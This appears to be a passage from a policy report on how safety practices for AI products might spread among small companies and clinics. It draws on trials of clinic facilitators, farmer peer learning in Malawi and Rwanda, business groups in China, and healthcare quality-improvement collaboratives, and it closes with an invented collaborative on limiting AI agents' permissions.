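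Each step has a counterpart in the clinic trials, but the facilitators had some advantages that this adviser would lack. They could tell a clinic that 62% of its eligible patients were getting a treatment and compare that with other clinics, while the start-up begins with no figure and has to build its own measure. Facilitators also had guidelines based on large medical trials. Even those can change, as the advice on aspirin did in 2021, but advice on AI agents has changed within months, so an adviser trained in January may need retraining by the summer.

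Advising a software company is easier in other respects, because the company can change its product for every customer in a day, whereas a facilitator has to change people's habits one clinic at a time. If the receptionist serves 50 clinics, 18 hours with its builder could protect patients at all of them. That is a strong reason to send advisers to small developers before small deployers, at least for problems that the builder can fix. The clinics would still have to check their own bypass lists and make sure someone reads the requests.

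### Who would send the adviser, and who would let them in

The Regional Extension Centers found that doctors trusted organisations they already knew, such as medical societies, universities and groups that had helped them before. An AI programme could probably save time by paying such organisations to hire advisers, instead of setting up a national office that start-ups wouldn't know. A regional health body might hire advisers for builders of medical products, and a university or trade association could hire them for general software firms. A government AI institute could train the advisers and answer their hardest questions, but it is unlikely to have enough staff to visit thousands of companies. If each adviser can handle 20 firms a year, a programme would need 50 advisers to reach 1,000 firms annually.

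Advisers would need two kinds of knowledge that few people have together. When the Regional Extension Centers began, few people understood both computers and clinics, so the centres built mixed teams. One member of staff said that both kinds of expert had to visit together or they would waste the doctor's time. In EvidenceNOW, facilitators' professional background didn't predict their success, so a patient former programmer who can call a safety specialist may be a better choice than a specialist who tends to lecture.

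Commercial IT providers are another possibility, because many small businesses already pay one to look after their cyber security. Evidence from farming is somewhat encouraging. When researchers in India gave seed dealers information and trial kits for the flood-tolerant rice, adoption among farmers rose by 56%, partly because the dealers wanted to sell more seed. The dealers' interest happened to match the farmers', but an IT provider that earns a commission on monitoring software will recommend it even to a firm whose real problem is that its agent can delete customer records. Model suppliers could also send advisers. They would know their own models best but would have little reason to suggest a competitor's safer model.

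Persuading firms to take part may be harder than finding someone to visit them. Few businesses in NAB's survey wanted guidance on AI from a trusted adviser. Start-ups also have more to keep confidential than most clinics do. An adviser would see unreleased products, customers' data and embarrassing failures, and might visit a direct competitor the following week. A confidentiality agreement would help, but it would also make it harder to pass ideas between firms, as good facilitators did between clinics. The adviser could perhaps share a type of test without saying whose product had failed it.

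Founders will also want to know whether the adviser reports to a regulator. If a visit can lead to a fine, the companies with the worst problems have the most reason to refuse it. But a promise of complete secrecy would be hard to defend if an adviser found that a product was endangering patients and the company wouldn't fix it. A workable rule might be that the adviser keeps ordinary faults confidential, and that the adviser and the company agree in writing, before the first visit, on the few kinds of danger the adviser must report.

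Even a willing founder may not have 18 hours to spare. Many Regional Extension Centers saved advisers' time by bringing together doctors who used the same software, so that one clinic could share its solution with the others without another visit from an adviser.

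## Learning from peers through ordinary contact

Small organisations also learn from one another without an adviser to bring them together. Clinic managers phone a friend at the next clinic, founders compare notes over dinner, and programmers copy each other's code. If safety practices spread this way, a programme could help a few early adopters and leave them to teach the rest. Agricultural ministries have long counted on farmers to teach one another, largely because they can't afford to visit them all. In Malawi, many government advisers each cover 30 to 50 villages or more.

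### A ring of twelve firms

Whether safety practices can realistically spread through ordinary contact depends partly on how many examples people need to see before they change what they do. People often think about this with the threshold model, which *Making networks work for policy* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2016) traces to Granovetter's 1978 work on collective behaviour such as riots and voting. In the model's simplest form, an organisation adopts a practice once at least *k* of its contacts have.

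Imagine 12 firms arranged like the hours on a clock, each in contact with the two nearest firms on either side. The firm at 12 o'clock knows the firms at 10, 11, 1 and 2. If *k* = 1, so that a firm adopts a practice once one of its contacts has, a programme can start with any firm. Suppose it persuades the firm at 12 to test its chatbot every month. That firm's four contacts copy it, their contacts copy them, and after three rounds all 12 firms are testing.

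If *k* = 2, one testing firm isn't enough to persuade another, so the programme has to start with at least two. Suppose it picks the firms at 12 and 1, which are next to each other. The firms at 11 and 2 each know both of them and start testing. The firms at 10 and 3 then have two testing contacts each, and after five rounds everyone is testing. If the programme instead picks 12 and 6, on opposite sides of the clock, it costs just as much, but no other firm ever starts testing because none knows both.

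Of the 66 possible pairs, 48 reach everyone and 18 reach nobody, so a programme that chose its pair at random would fail completely about a quarter of the time. With *k* = 3, even three neighbouring firms would convince nobody. The choice of first adopters therefore matters most when people need several examples before they are convinced. Spreading the help as widely as possible can be the worst option, even though it seems fair.

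A practice can also stop spreading partway through a less regular network. *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network of eight farmers. When each farmer needs two informed contacts to learn the practice, 40% of the possible starting pairs teach nobody, and even the best pairs teach only three of the other six farmers.

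Someone might need more than one example before looking into a new method, because learning it takes time and asking about it can mean admitting ignorance. A farmer who expects to end up unconvinced has little reason to ask, and one neighbour's experience may not change that. The number of examples needed should be higher when the likely benefit is small, or when each neighbour's experience is a poor guide because good weather could explain a good harvest just as well. By contrast, people probably need to hear from only one person that a firm is hiring.

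### Choosing the first farmers in Malawi

Beaman and colleagues tested these ideas in 200 Malawian villages where almost nobody used pit planting, a method of sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water. It raised yields by about 44% for the trained farmers who took it up. In every village, a government adviser trained two "seed farmers" to pass the method on, and only the way of choosing them differed between villages.

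In 50 villages, the adviser picked the two farmers as usual. For the next 100, the researchers used a map of who talked to whom about farming, made by interviewing more than 80% of households. In 50 of these villages, they chose the pair that would spread the method best if *k* were about 2, which usually meant two well-connected farmers with contacts in common. In the other 50, they assumed a *k* of about 1, which usually meant one well-connected farmer and one nearer the edge of the network. In the last 50 villages, they assumed a *k* of about 2 again, but guessed who knew whom from where people lived.

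| How the two seed farmers were chosen | Villages where anyone else had adopted by year 3 | Other farmers using the method in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| By the adviser, as usual | 54% | 7.5% |
| Two well-connected farmers | 85% | 11.1% |
| One well-connected, one nearer the edge | 73% | 8.1% |
| From where people lived | 73% | 8.8% |

The difference between 54% and 85% is large and unlikely to be due to chance. In almost half the villages where seed farmers were chosen the usual way, there was no sign that the method had spread, though Beaman and colleagues surveyed only about 30 households in each village and may have missed an adopter in some. The third-year figures come from 141 villages in two of the three districts, and the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

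The evidence that farmers need two examples is weaker. In the first year, farmers who knew both trained seed farmers were 6.2 percentage points more likely to say they knew how to plant in pits than farmers who knew neither. Farmers who knew only one were 1.7 points more likely. In the second year, farmers who knew both were 3.9 points more likely to use the method than farmers who knew neither, compared with 1.2 points for those who knew one, but that difference between knowing two and knowing one was not statistically significant. The trial's results also don't rule out that one well-connected seed farmer is as effective as two.

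Interviewing most of a village is far too expensive for an ordinary programme. An adviser could instead ask a few random farmers whom they talk to about farming, then follow up the names they give. Beaman and colleagues estimate from simulations that about seven interviews of this kind could get 84% to 90% of the benefit of the best choice. Someone planning to help small AI developers could interview founders in the same way in an afternoon. If three of seven founders say they take technical questions to the same person, that person's company is probably a good place to start.

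### Trained farmers who didn't teach

The people trained to spread a practice also have to adopt it themselves. Even with a small gift for doing so, only 30% of Malawi's trained seed farmers planted in pits in the first year. More training can increase adoption among the people trained without necessarily spreading the practice to others. *Seeing is believing?* (Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu, 2017) studied villages that already had "contact farmers", whose job was to learn from government advisers and teach their neighbours. In randomly chosen villages, the contact farmers also attended a three-day central course on a new technique. They became much more likely to use it, but this had little effect on other farmers.

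An earlier version of the paper, also called *Seeing is Believing?*, reports that, as an exception, other men did take up the technique they thought would save labour. A script that replaces an afternoon of manual test calls might spread among AI developers for the same reason, but a rule requiring someone to read 50 transcripts every Friday probably won't.

Perhaps the contact farmers had no reason to teach. *Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2019) tested this in another Malawian trial, covering 168 villages. Some villages had one "lead farmer", a respected early adopter. Others had five "peer farmers", meant to be ordinary members of the village, and some had only the government adviser. In half the villages of each kind, the people teaching the new methods could earn a reward if other farmers learned about the methods in the first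 year and used them in the second. The rewards, such as fertiliser, seeds or a bicycle, were worth about $80 per village in total.

According to J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, 81% of peer farmers who were offered a reward held at least one demonstration or training session, compared with 39% of those who weren't. Other farmers became 14 percentage points more likely to try pit planting where peer farmers could earn a reward, and 7 points more likely where lead farmers could. Rewarding government advisers had no effect on pit planting. Peer farmers, lead farmers and advisers who weren't offered rewards had less effect.

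*Social Learning and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2014), an earlier version of the study, found that villagers talked more regularly with lead farmers than with the average peer farmer, so the peer farmers' advantage didn't come from popularity. Peer farmers were most persuasive when their farms were similar in size to their listeners' farms and used similar inputs, which suggests that people want to know whether a method will work for someone in their position. Similarly, a five-person start-up may find another five-person start-up more convincing than a safety engineer from a frontier lab. But the trial compared five peer farmers with one lead farmer to keep costs equal. BenYishay and Mobarak found the same pattern in a smaller comparison of villages with similar numbers of communicators per person.

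Rewards also seem to help elsewhere. *Incentivizing Social Learning for the Diffusion of Sustainable Agriculture*, by Adjognon, Nguyen Huy and colleagues, found that trained farmers in Burkina Faso passed on more of what they had learned when payments depended on adoption. A funder could pay a start-up for each other company that began testing its own product because of the start-up. The funder would have to check more than once, because a company can run a test once for an inspection and then abandon it, whereas someone can verify a farmer's pits by visiting the field and counting them.

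### When the neighbours end up worse off

A recent trial in Rwanda is less encouraging. Duflo, Keniston and colleagues (2026), in *Chat Over Coffee?*, followed 1,594 coffee farmers in 27 villages who had applied for training in tree care. The training was intensive, with monthly sessions for most of a year and six refreshers in the next. The researchers gave places to 25%, 50% or 75% of applicants, depending on the village, to see how training more farmers affected their untrained neighbours.

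The trained farmers learned a lot, but the knowledge did not spread to their friends or to farmers on neighbouring plots. Untrained farmers who had more trained friends at the start used less fertiliser, mulch and labour, and inspections of their trees showed that they followed the recommended practices less. Untrained farmers' yields were 27% lower in the villages where most applicants got training than in those where few did, but this estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 27 villages.

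Duflo and colleagues think the training changed who helped whom. Trained farmers gained 0.34 new friends on average, almost all from their own training group, and appear to have shared scarce labour and materials with one another, which left less for everyone else.

Much of this wouldn't apply to AI companies, since any number of them can copy the same set of test calls. But experienced safety staff are in short supply. If an accelerator, a programme that gives a batch of start-ups money and a few months of training, teaches ten founders why they need such staff, those ten may hire the few people available and leave none for companies outside the batch. The programme would look successful to anyone who compared companies inside and outside it, even if no more testing happened overall.

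The Rwandan trial also shows how far people's answers can differ from what they do. Trained farmers' reported use of the recommended practices was 0.32 standard deviations higher than that of untrained farmers in the same village. When inspectors looked at the trees, the difference was 0.02. A survey of founders just back from a safety workshop could easily overstate the workshop's effect in the same way.

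### Business owners who met every month

Founders may be better than farmers at learning from one another, because running a business already involves a lot of talking to other businesses. The best evidence comes from an experiment in Nanchang, in south-eastern China. Cai and Szeidl (2018), in *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, invited young firms to join business associations and chose 2,820 of those that expressed interest. They randomly assigned 1,500 to groups of about ten and told the other 1,320 that there was no room.

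The owners in each group met once a month for a year, without a set curriculum. They usually toured one member's firm and then spent hours discussing matters such as borrowing, hiring and finding customers. Average attendance was 87%, helped by an official certificate for those who went to at least ten of the 12 meetings.

By the end of the year, the meetings had raised sales by 8.1% compared with firms without a group, and a year later the gain was 10.3%. Management practices also improved, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Firms placed by chance in a group with larger firms grew faster, which makes it more likely that the owners were learning from their peers or finding business through them. Cai and Szeidl estimate that the profit gains were about twice the cost of the meetings, including the owners' time.

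They then tested whether rivals share information. They told randomly chosen owners about a government grant for firms, which a competitor could use to take their customers. Separately, they told randomly chosen owners about a high-yield savings product for personal money, which didn't threaten anyone's business. Then they checked whether the other members of each group applied.

In groups with few competitors, having at least one informed member made uninformed owners 41 percentage points more likely to apply for the grant. In groups with many competitors, the increase was only about 20 points. For the savings product, the increase was about 35 points in both kinds of group, so owners seem to have held back specifically the information that could help a competitor, though not completely. Cai and Szeidl mention that Hardy and McCasland found that a new weaving technique in Ghana also spread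 less when competition was stronger.

Regular contact also mattered. Some owners also went to a one-off meeting with members of other groups, where they found far fewer business partners. Cai and Szeidl asked these owners how much money they would entrust to another owner in an imaginary investment, and they named nearly four times as much for someone in their regular group as for someone from the one-off meeting. A founder who is unlikely to tell a stranger at a conference that her product lost a call about chest pain might tell someone she has met every month for a year.

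These results are among the strongest evidence on peer learning, but the firms had volunteered, and what they learned made them money. Safety testing may not make firms money, since much of its benefit goes to other people.

### Why safeguards are hard to copy

A Malawian farmer can see a neighbour's planting pits from the path. Similarly, a founder who tries a competitor's AI receptionist can hear whether it says it is software and find out how quickly it transfers a caller to a person. Such practices could spread by imitation. But the founder can't tell from the call which patient records the software can open, or whether anyone tested it before the last update.

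Even a founder who knows that a friend's company tests its product will learn little about whether testing helps from how the company is doing. Suppose an untested product has a 2% chance of a serious failure each month and testing halves it to 1%. Over a year, about 78% of the companies that don't test will have no serious failure (0.98¹² ≈ 0.78), compared with 89% of those that do (0.99¹² ≈ 0.89). Most companies in both groups will therefore say that nothing happened, even though testing halves the monthly risk. On Beaman and colleagues' account, people should need more examples when experience is this noisy.

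A company that tests can show its peers the failures it caught, which are more convincing than a year without incidents. If a founder plays a friend a recording of a call in which the software files a heart attack as a routine request, the friend can try the same call on her own product. If it fails too, she has seen the value of the test within an hour, and *k* might be 1.

But this requires the founder to admit the failure, possibly to someone who sells to the same clinics. A customer who hears about the failure may not ask whether the company has fixed it. Competitors have some reason to be open, since a scandal about one AI receptionist could put clinics off all of them, but each company would prefer that the others admit their failures.

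The farm and business trials suggest different choices of partner. People learn most readily from someone in a similar position, but similar companies are often competitors, so the best partner may be a company with the same kind of product and different customers. For example, a firm that answers phones for vets in Scotland has most of the same problems with accents, urgent calls and misheard medicines as one that answers phones for family doctors in Yorkshire, and it has little to lose by discussing them.

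Clinics can learn from each other more easily than builders can, because a clinic in Barnsley has little reason to hide its problems from one in Doncaster. A list of clinics willing to talk, with their phone numbers, would have helped the Barnsley manager who had nowhere to ask about AI receptionists. But clinics would still depend on the builder for most fixes.

### Founders, code and staff

AI companies already have several kinds of informal contact, though nobody appears to have measured how well safety practices spread through any of them. Accelerators look promising under the threshold model because everyone in a batch can get to know everyone else. If two of ten companies test their products and *k* = 2, the other eight all have enough examples to start testing too. But founders also copy each other's priorities. If the admired companies in the batch release a new feature every week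 and test nothing, the others may conclude that this is how to succeed.

Safety practices are easier to see in open-source communities, whose members publish code for anyone to use and improve. A developer can read another project's tests and copy them without asking permission or trusting the author's account of how well they work. Developers also copy the permissions that other projects give their agents. If the example code that everyone starts from gives an agent access to the whole customer database, many products will probably do the same. Changing that example could do more than persuading developers one by one, but it wouldn't help them much with judging borderline answers.

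People who change jobs can bring that judgement with them. An engineer who has spent two years reading transcripts at a frontier lab can do the work herself at a start-up instead of having to persuade it by example. This may be the best way for a difficult practice to spread, but it is slow, and small companies usually can't match a lab's pay. A five-person company that loses its only tester may also lose the practice unless someone else has learned to run the tests.

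People can also learn from peers in communities of practice, groups of people who do similar work and keep in touch to share what they learn. Since 2023, one has connected researchers, policymakers and people putting AI into use in health care in low- and middle-income countries, with the aim of developing responsible AI together. Its members can discuss rules, ethics and everyday operation with others who face similar local conditions, which the Malawian results suggest is valuable. But in Rwanda, having many well-trained friends did not guarantee that a farmer learned anything from them. Likewise, we can't tell from a description of a community's activities whether its members' systems are safer than they would have been otherwise.

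## Structured collaboratives

In a quality-improvement collaborative, teams from many organisations work on one problem for a fixed period, test changes, and measure and compare the results. Hospitals and clinics have run hundreds of collaboratives since the 1990s. They are a more organised way for peers to learn from one another than a community of practice, which can carry on for years without anyone knowing what it has achieved. Each collaborative has a target, so its members can check at the end whether they reached it.

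### How a collaborative runs

Most collaboratives follow a model called the Breakthrough Series, which the doctor Paul Batalden sketched in 1994. The steps below come from *The Breakthrough Series* (2003) by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American organisation that Batalden helped found. The institute has run dozens of these programmes.

The organisers begin by choosing a topic. It should be one where usual practice falls well short of what the evidence supports, and where closing the gap would clearly help patients. At least a few organisations should already have closed it, which rules out problems that nobody knows how to solve.

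They then recruit 5 to 15 experts, some of whom have achieved unusually good results in their own clinics. The experts write a "change package", a list of changes backed by good evidence. Organisations apply to join, and each one names a team and a senior leader who will support it. Before the first meeting, the team sets an aim and collects data on its current performance.

The teams usually meet three times, for two days each. At the first meeting they mostly listen to the experts, and at the later ones they learn more from each other. Between meetings they try out changes in their own organizations, send in a one-page monthly report with a chart of their results, and get help by phone, email and visits. A collaborative has between 12 and 160 teams and lasts 6 to 15 months.

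Teams first try changes on a small scale, in a cycle called plan-do-study-act. Suppose a clinic wants fewer callers to hang up on its AI receptionist. It plans to put callers through to a person after the AI fails once to understand their name, instead of three times, and expects the front desk to be busier. It does this on a single Tuesday morning. It then studies the results and finds that 4 of 50 callers hung up, compared with 9 of 50 the Tuesday before, and that the staff coped. It acts by trying the change for a whole week, including Monday, when the phones are busiest. One morning's results are weak evidence, but the test takes little effort and the clinic can quickly reverse a change that was a mistake.

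The first collaborative aimed to cut the rate of caesarean births by at least 30% in a year. About 15% of the organisations cut it by a quarter or more, half cut it by 10% to 25%, and roughly a third cut it by less than 10%, if at all. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement calls these results encouraging, but there was no comparison group. The institute also has an interest in collaboratives looking effective, because it trains people to run them.

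### What the reviews found

Most published accounts of collaboratives report success, but this is weak evidence because most compare the teams only with their own past. *Evidence for the impact of quality improvement collaboratives* (Schouten, Hulscher and colleagues, 2008) found 72 papers with data on results, 60 of which described studies without a control group. Of those 60, 53 reported improvements, and more than half relied on figures the teams supplied.

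The other 12 papers covered nine controlled studies, seven of which found some effect. Only two of the nine were randomised. One, based on the Breakthrough Series, found no effect on the care of children with asthma. The other tested a different kind of collaborative, for newborn intensive care. In hospitals that took part, 55% of the babies studied got a drug for their lungs in the delivery room, compared with 18% in other hospitals. This large change in practice didn't significantly reduce deaths, and 20 of 23 secondary measures of care didn't improve.

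A later, larger review, *Are quality improvement collaboratives effective?* (Wells, Tamir and colleagues, 2018), included 64 studies, ten of them cluster-randomised. In 83% of the studies, at least one of the main measures was reported to have improved. A study with several main measures can meet that test by luck. If it has five independent measures and each has a 5% chance of improving by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. *Quality improvement collaboratives can improve clinical processes and patient outcomes*, a summary by the British health research funder NIHR, reports a stricter test. In 73% of the studies, at least half of the main measures improved by a statistically significant amount, so luck of this kind probably explains little of the success.

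Other problems may explain more. Fewer than a third of the studies met established criteria for quality and reporting, and Wells and colleagues think publication bias is likely. *How and under what circumstances do quality improvement collaboratives lead to better outcomes?* (Zamboni, Baker and colleagues, 2020) adds that many studies count only the organisations that finished. If ten of 30 hospitals leave because they are not improving, the remaining 20 will look good even if the collaborative did nothing for them. Counting successes also hides their size, because an improvement of one percentage point counts as much as one of 30.

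Still, Wells and colleagues found that the successful collaboratives mostly dealt with fairly straightforward parts of care, where the evidence was strong and practice clearly differed from an accepted guideline. Few AI safety practices have evidence that strong, but the finding is useful for choosing a topic. Limiting what an agent can access, for example, is at least closer to straightforward than deciding whether an odd transcript is dangerous.

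*The effectiveness of the quality improvement collaborative strategy* (Garcia-Elorrio, Rowe and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 29 studies from 12 low- and middle-income countries. In clinics and hospitals, collaboratives alone typically improved patients' health by less than two percentage points. When the programme also trained staff, health outcomes that aren't percentages typically improved by 111.6 points. The review measured these outcomes by their relative change, so an effect can exceed 100. For example, if a figure rises from 10 to 21 while the comparison group stays the same, the effect is 110 points.

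The median of 111.6 doesn't deserve much weight. It is halfway between the lowest effect, 96.0, and the highest, 127.1, as it would be if there were only two results. Garcia-Elorrio and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence as generally low to very low. Most of the studies followed the same places over time without a control group, so other improvements during those years could have contributed to the effects. But the direction makes sense, because teams can't learn to treat a sick newborn from each other if none of them knows how. A group of founders who have never written a safety test will have the same difficulty.

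### Stroke care in north-west England

Randomised trials show more modest results than the reviews' success counts suggest. In Stroke 90:10, hospitals in north-west England tried to give stroke patients nine recommended kinds of care, such as a brain scan within 24 hours, at least 90% of the time. Power, Tyrrell and colleagues (2014), in *Did a quality improvement collaborative make stroke care better?*, randomly assigned 12 hospital trusts (public bodies that each run one or more hospitals) to join in January 2009 and another 12 to wait a year. They had enough data to analyse 18 of the 24 trusts.

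The main results use an all-or-nothing measure. The items are split into two groups, four for the first hours after a stroke and five for rehabilitation, and a patient counts as a success only if they got every item in the group. Even if a hospital delivers each of four items to 80% of patients, only 41% (0.8⁴) get all four, assuming the items are delivered independently.

| Patients who received every item | Late 2008 | Late 2009 | Change in points |
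|---|---|---|---|
| First hours, collaborative | 19.6% | 42.3% | 22.7 |
| First hours, waiting | 24.3% | 37.5% | 13.2 |
| Rehabilitation, collaborative | 27.3% | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Rehabilitation, waiting | 21.9% | 33.2% | 11.3 |

More than half of the 22.7-point rise would probably have happened without the collaborative, since stroke care was getting a lot of national attention at the time. Without the waiting hospitals for comparison, the organisers might have credited the collaborative with all of it. After adjustment, Power and colleagues estimated the benefit at 10.9% for the first hours and 11.2% for rehabilitation. Both confidence intervals run from just over 1% to about 21%, so the true benefit could be very small.

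The average also hides large differences between the items. The share of patients weighed rose from 58% to 88% in the collaborative, but only from 62% to 69% in the waiting hospitals. For brain scans within 24 hours, the two groups improved by almost the same amount. A nurse on the stroke ward can decide to weigh every patient, whereas a quick scan also depends on other departments. Power and colleagues suggest that collaboratives may work best for simple changes that the team controls, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it would need its own trial.

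If they are right, collaboratives may help small AI companies more with problems the companies can fix themselves. A five-person company needs only an afternoon to change which records its agent can open, but it doesn't control how well its supplier's model understands a Barnsley accent, and meeting 20 other companies with the same complaint won't fix the model.

### Why some hospitals held back

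The modest results led to a second study, *How collaborative are quality improvement collaboratives* (Carter, Ozieranski and colleagues, 2014), based on interviews with 32 staff from 11 of the stroke hospitals and a group discussion with the organisers.

Some sharing clearly worked. One team put up a whiteboard showing which items each patient had received and described it at a meeting, and the idea then spread through the whole collaborative. The same team borrowed another hospital's tick-box form and adapted it. Staff also said that the meetings gave them energy for the dull months in between, and that joining had got their own chief executives to listen to them.

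But taking part was a lot of work on top of people's normal jobs. Attendance at the meetings averaged 88%, but teams sent in only half of their monthly reports and took part in 30% of the online sessions. One hospital never sent a report. Participants complained about teams that collected everyone's ideas and offered none of their own. One organiser recalled people who were "bums on seats at the learning sessions" and contributed nothing.

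Hospitals that already did well couldn't see what they would gain from learning to do what they were already doing, although they had the most to teach. Some hospitals were also bidding against each other to become specialist stroke centres, which gave them a reason to keep good ideas to themselves, like the business owners in Nanchang who didn't tell competitors about a grant.

Measurement had both benefits and drawbacks. One team learned from its monthly figures that it was failing to weigh its healthiest patients, even though they could stand on the scales. But as the figures accumulated, they began to work like a league table. Staff at one hospital had worked hard and improved on all nine items, but their managers noticed only that the hospital was in the bottom quarter.

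Hospitals also differed in how much they supported their teams. Some sent a chief executive along, while one sent mostly junior staff, who felt out of their depth and couldn't change much when they returned. The founder of a small AI company can easily attend, which removes this obstacle. But rivalry is likely to be worse among AI companies, because they go bankrupt more often than hospitals.

Carter and colleagues did the interviews after the first analysis found a disappointingly weak result, so they were looking for explanations, and staff had to recall events from a year or more earlier. The interviews can show that free-riding happened, but not how much it reduced improvement.

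### When teams make changes and patients don't benefit

A collaborative can also get people to do many things that do not help. *A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results* (Zubkoff, Zimolzak and colleagues, 2024) reports a stepped-wedge trial at American medical centres for military veterans. The trial addressed abnormal test results that might mean lung or bowel cancer and that nobody followed up in time. Twelve centres enrolled and 11 completed the online programme, which lasted six months after a preparation period. Each centre received software that searched its records for patients whose results staff had probably missed.

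The 11 teams made 47 changes between them, and all got the software running, though none had used it before. Yet follow-up of possible bowel cancer changed by −0.8 percentage points (95% interval −6.9 to 5.3) and follow-up of possible lung cancer by 0.4 points (−5.2 to 5.9). These intervals are consistent with a small benefit, but not with the gains of 11 or 12 points that the researchers had designed the trial to detect.

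A possible reason is that none of the 11 centres gave doctors more time to review results and act on them. Ten made it easier for patients to see their own results, and six cut down on needless alerts to doctors. Zubkoff and colleagues also couldn't make sure that teams acted on what the software found. An AI company could easily have the same problem if it sets up a working monitoring dashboard but doesn't assign anyone to read it.

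The pandemic also pulled staff away, so this wasn't an ideal test, and some centres were already doing well. Follow-up doubled from 27.8% to 55.6% at the centre with the lowest starting rate, but rose only from 90.6% to 94.0% at the best one. Zubkoff and colleagues conclude that collaboratives may suit organisations that start low. That is plausible, but it rests on one centre picked out because its figures were the worst. As they mention, such figures tend to improve by themselves, since bad luck is usually part of the reason for them.

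An English trial achieved more adoption but no greater benefit for patients. Scrimshire, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Quality Improvement for Surgical Teams (QIST)*, assigned 41 hospital trusts to one of two collaboratives for hip and knee replacements, and 27 took part. In one collaborative, hospitals learned to test patients for anaemia before surgery, so that fewer would need blood transfusions. In the other, they learned to remove a common bacterium from patients' noses and skin to prevent infections. Each group served as the comparison for the other, so every hospital got help with one of the two practices.

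None of the hospitals used either practice at the start. During the year of measurement, 61% of operations in the anaemia group included the anaemia test, and 74% in the infection group included the treatment against bacteria. These rates are high for new practices, but transfusions were no rarer in the anaemia group (2.9% of operations, against 2.3% in the infection group), and deep infections with the bacterium were about as common in both groups (0.13% and 0.14%). Taking part cost about £37,000 per trust.

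Part of the explanation may be that hospitals tested for anaemia but often didn't treat it. Of the 885 patients who were anaemic by the World Health Organization's definition, 431 got no treatment for it. Some hospitals had chosen a narrower definition, which the organisers allowed so that each hospital could adapt the practice to its own needs. A start-up could have the same problem with fidelity if it adopts monthly test calls but decides for itself which failures count. It could do all the testing and fix very little.

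The infection result may simply reflect how rare these infections were. There were only 26 in more than 19,000 operations, so the study could easily have missed the effect of even a treatment that prevented a third of them. The researchers had expected a rate of 0.75%, more than five times what they saw.

Success on a small scale doesn't guarantee success on a large one either. *Improving care at scale* reports that small projects had reduced deaths after emergency abdominal surgery before a team tried a similar approach across the United Kingdom. The national trial covered 93 hospitals and found no improvement in survival, according to *Health-related quality of life after emergency abdominal surgery*.

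### Which part of a collaborative does the work

A collaborative combines several kinds of help, and someone with a small budget needs to know which ones to pay for. The best evidence comes from NIATx 200, a trial of 201 addiction clinics in five American states. *Disseminating quality improvement* (Quanbeck, Gustafson and colleagues, 2011) describes how every clinic spent six months on each of three goals: shorter waits for treatment, keeping more patients in treatment, and admitting more new patients. Every clinic also got the same online kit, with instructions, case studies and ways to measure progress, and the trial varied only the help that came with it.

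A lottery put the clinics into four groups, whose sizes *Influence of participation in a quality improvement collaborative on staff perceptions* gives:

- 49 clinics could join a monthly group phone call with experts and other clinics.
- 54 sent teams to learning sessions, which were conferences of several days, twice a year.
- 50 had a coach, who visited once, phoned every month and answered emails.
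- 48 got all three.

The coaches did much the same work as the facilitators in the trials of advisers. According to *Systems consultation*, they had clinics do a "walkthrough", in which staff go through the admission process as a patient would. The coaches then helped the staff map out the work, find places to improve it and test changes. A founder could do the equivalent by phoning her own AI receptionist and pretending to be a patient with chest pain.

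| Help | Fall in waiting time | Rise in new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Group calls | not significant | not significant |
| Learning sessions | 3.5 days | not significant |
| Coaching | 4.6 days | 19.5% |
| All three | 4.7 days | 8.9% |

No group kept significantly more patients in treatment. Coaching cost $2,878 per clinic and the full combination cost $7,930. These figures exclude what the clinics spent. Learning sessions took whole teams away from work for days, so the combination was probably even more expensive relative to coaching.

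The gap between 19.5% and 8.9% in new patients could be luck, so it doesn't establish that meetings made coaching less effective. Quanbeck and colleagues planned for enough clinics to detect a difference of roughly 14%, and this gap is smaller. They had warned beforehand that clinics getting all three kinds of help might hear conflicting advice or feel pushed. It is safer to conclude that the extra $5,000 bought no improvement the researchers could measure.

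The trial also can't show how much better any of this help was than none, because every group received some. Even the clinics with only group calls had the online kit and had agreed to collect data. The lack of a significant effect from the calls suggests that waiting times weren't falling much in general, but a group without help would have shown whether that was true.

Peers may still be useful despite this result. A coach who has seen ten clinics solve a problem can pass the solution to the eleventh, or put it in touch with one of the ten. But the trial is evidence against assuming that a monthly group call, the cheapest thing an AI programme could offer, will change what companies do.

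### The Health AI Partnership

The Practice Network of the Health AI Partnership, an American group that helps health care organisations adopt AI, is perhaps the closest existing programme to a collaborative for safe AI in small organisations. It began with five under-resourced health organisations. The network gives them technical help from specialists and puts them in touch with one another as they choose and use AI tools. Combining coaching with peer learning is sensible in light of NIATx 200, and the network reaches deployers that can't hire their own experts.

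Nobody appears to have published a controlled measurement of the network's results. The members may well test and monitor their tools better than they would have alone, but a description of the help they receive can't show this, let alone that their patients are safer. With only five organisations, the network's average also drops if one of them loses the manager who reads the transcripts, however good the advice was. The network could still learn something useful by recording a few simple figures before each new member joins, such as how many test cases the organisation ran in the previous three months.

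### A collaborative on what agents may do

Nobody seems to have run a trial of a collaborative for AI start-ups, so this example is invented. Suppose 20 small companies that sell AI agents spend nine months working on one topic, the permissions they give those agents.

Limiting AI agents' permissions fits the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's criteria fairly well. Official guidance already recommends giving an agent only the access it needs, many products probably give it more, and companies that do this properly could show the others how. Each company also controls its own agents' permissions, just as a clinic controls whether it weighs patients. The evidence is thinner than for aspirin after a stroke because no trial shows how many incidents tighter permissions prevent, although an agent can't delete records if it has no way to do so.

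The experts' change package might contain five items. Each agent gets its own account. It can read data but not change it, unless its job requires changes. It sees only the records it needs for its current task. A person approves any action the agent can't undo, and permissions that an agent hasn't used for 30 days expire.

The companies could measure how many customer records the agent could delete or send outside the company without anyone's approval. This is harder than counting permissions but more useful, because one administrator's permission can be more dangerous than thirty small ones. The companies should also track how many tasks the agent still completes, and how many approvals it asks for, since an employee who has to approve 200 actions a day will soon approve them without reading them.

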